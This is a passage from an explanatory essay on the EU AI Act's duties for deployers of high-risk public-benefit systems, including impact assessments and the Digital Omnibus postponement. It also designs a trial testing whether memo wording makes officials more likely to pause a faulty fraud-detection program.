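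The third duty requires public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and certain banks and insurers to assess how most high-risk systems would affect fundamental rights before they first use them. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27*, they must identify which groups are likely to be affected and what specific harms those groups could suffer. They must also describe how people will oversee the system and what they will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. They must send the results to the authority that supervises the market and update the assessment when circumstances change.

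A conscientious agency could use this document to set out its stopping rule and appeals process. But an agency could also complete it without speaking to any claimants, because Article 27 requires the deployer to identify the categories of people affected, and does not require it to consult them.

None of these three duties applies yet. They were due to start for benefit systems in August 2026, but in July *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

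| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| Already in force | Deployers must support their staff's understanding of AI, taking into account the people on whom they use it |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties on oversight, suspension and impact assessment for listed high-risk uses, including public benefits |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

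An agency that already has a fraud program may have until August 2030 to comply, if it started using the program before December 2027 and makes no significant change to the design. The same law weakened the duty on staff training. Deployers used to have to ensure that staff had a sufficient understanding of AI, and now they only have to take measures to support it. The law also lets deployers reuse parts of their data protection assessments when they assess effects on fundamental rights. This saves work, but it may encourage agencies to describe people as data subjects when they should be asking what will happen to those people if their money stops.

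### A trial of memo wording

An agency could test whether the wording of a memo matters by giving real reviewers the same audit in different words and counting how many choose to pause the system under each wording.

The two memos about the 100,000 people would make a poor test because one gives a percentage and the other a number of people, and only one mentions the lost income. If more officials paused after the second, it could be because they had learned something new. A fair trial would give everyone the same facts. Half the officials would read that the program "wrongly flagged 800 cases, 40% of the total, and payment stopped in each case". The other half would read that it "wrongly flagged 800 people, 40% of the total, and each person's payment stopped".

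The trial would have to be fairly large. Suppose that 50% of officials pause after reading about cases, and the researchers want to be able to detect a rise to 60%. With the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, meaning a four-in-five chance of detecting the rise if it is real, a standard approximation for the number of officials in each group is:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 385

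A slightly more exact formula gives about 390 officials in each group, or 780 in all. Few agencies have that many people with the authority to pause a system, so several agencies would have to take part. With only 100 officials in each group, the smallest rise the trial could reliably detect would be from 50% to about 69%. To detect a rise to 55%, it would need about 1,560 in each group.

Colleagues who compare memos would spoil the experiment. The researchers could avoid this by giving everyone in an office the same version, but people in one office tend to think alike, so the trial would then need even more participants.

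Some officials should receive a memo about a program that works well, with perhaps 2% of its flags wrong. If the word "people" leads them to pause that program just as often, the word has made them more nervous without improving their judgement. Turner's study left the same doubt, because nobody checked whether the additional findings were worth reporting.

The trial could also test Bandura's explanation if the researchers asked officials, before the decision, how guilty they would feel if they left the program on. Webber asked after the decision. The question itself might prompt officials to pause, so the researchers should ask it of only a random half of the officials. They should also ask how much officials dislike claimants.

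Running this trial on a live program would be unethical if the researchers expect one wording to leave innocent people without money for longer. They could use old audits in a training exercise instead, but officials might choose a pause more readily there than at work, because it would not create a backlog or annoy a minister. A live trial might be acceptable if an independent inspector received every audit at the same time as the officials and paused any program over the limit, whatever the officials decided.

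Half of the memos could also include the 5% rule. If officials always followed the rule, the wording would not matter, but they may not follow it, or may follow it more willingly after reading about people. To test whether the rule removes a ten-point effect of wording, the researchers would need about four times as many officials, or roughly 3,100.
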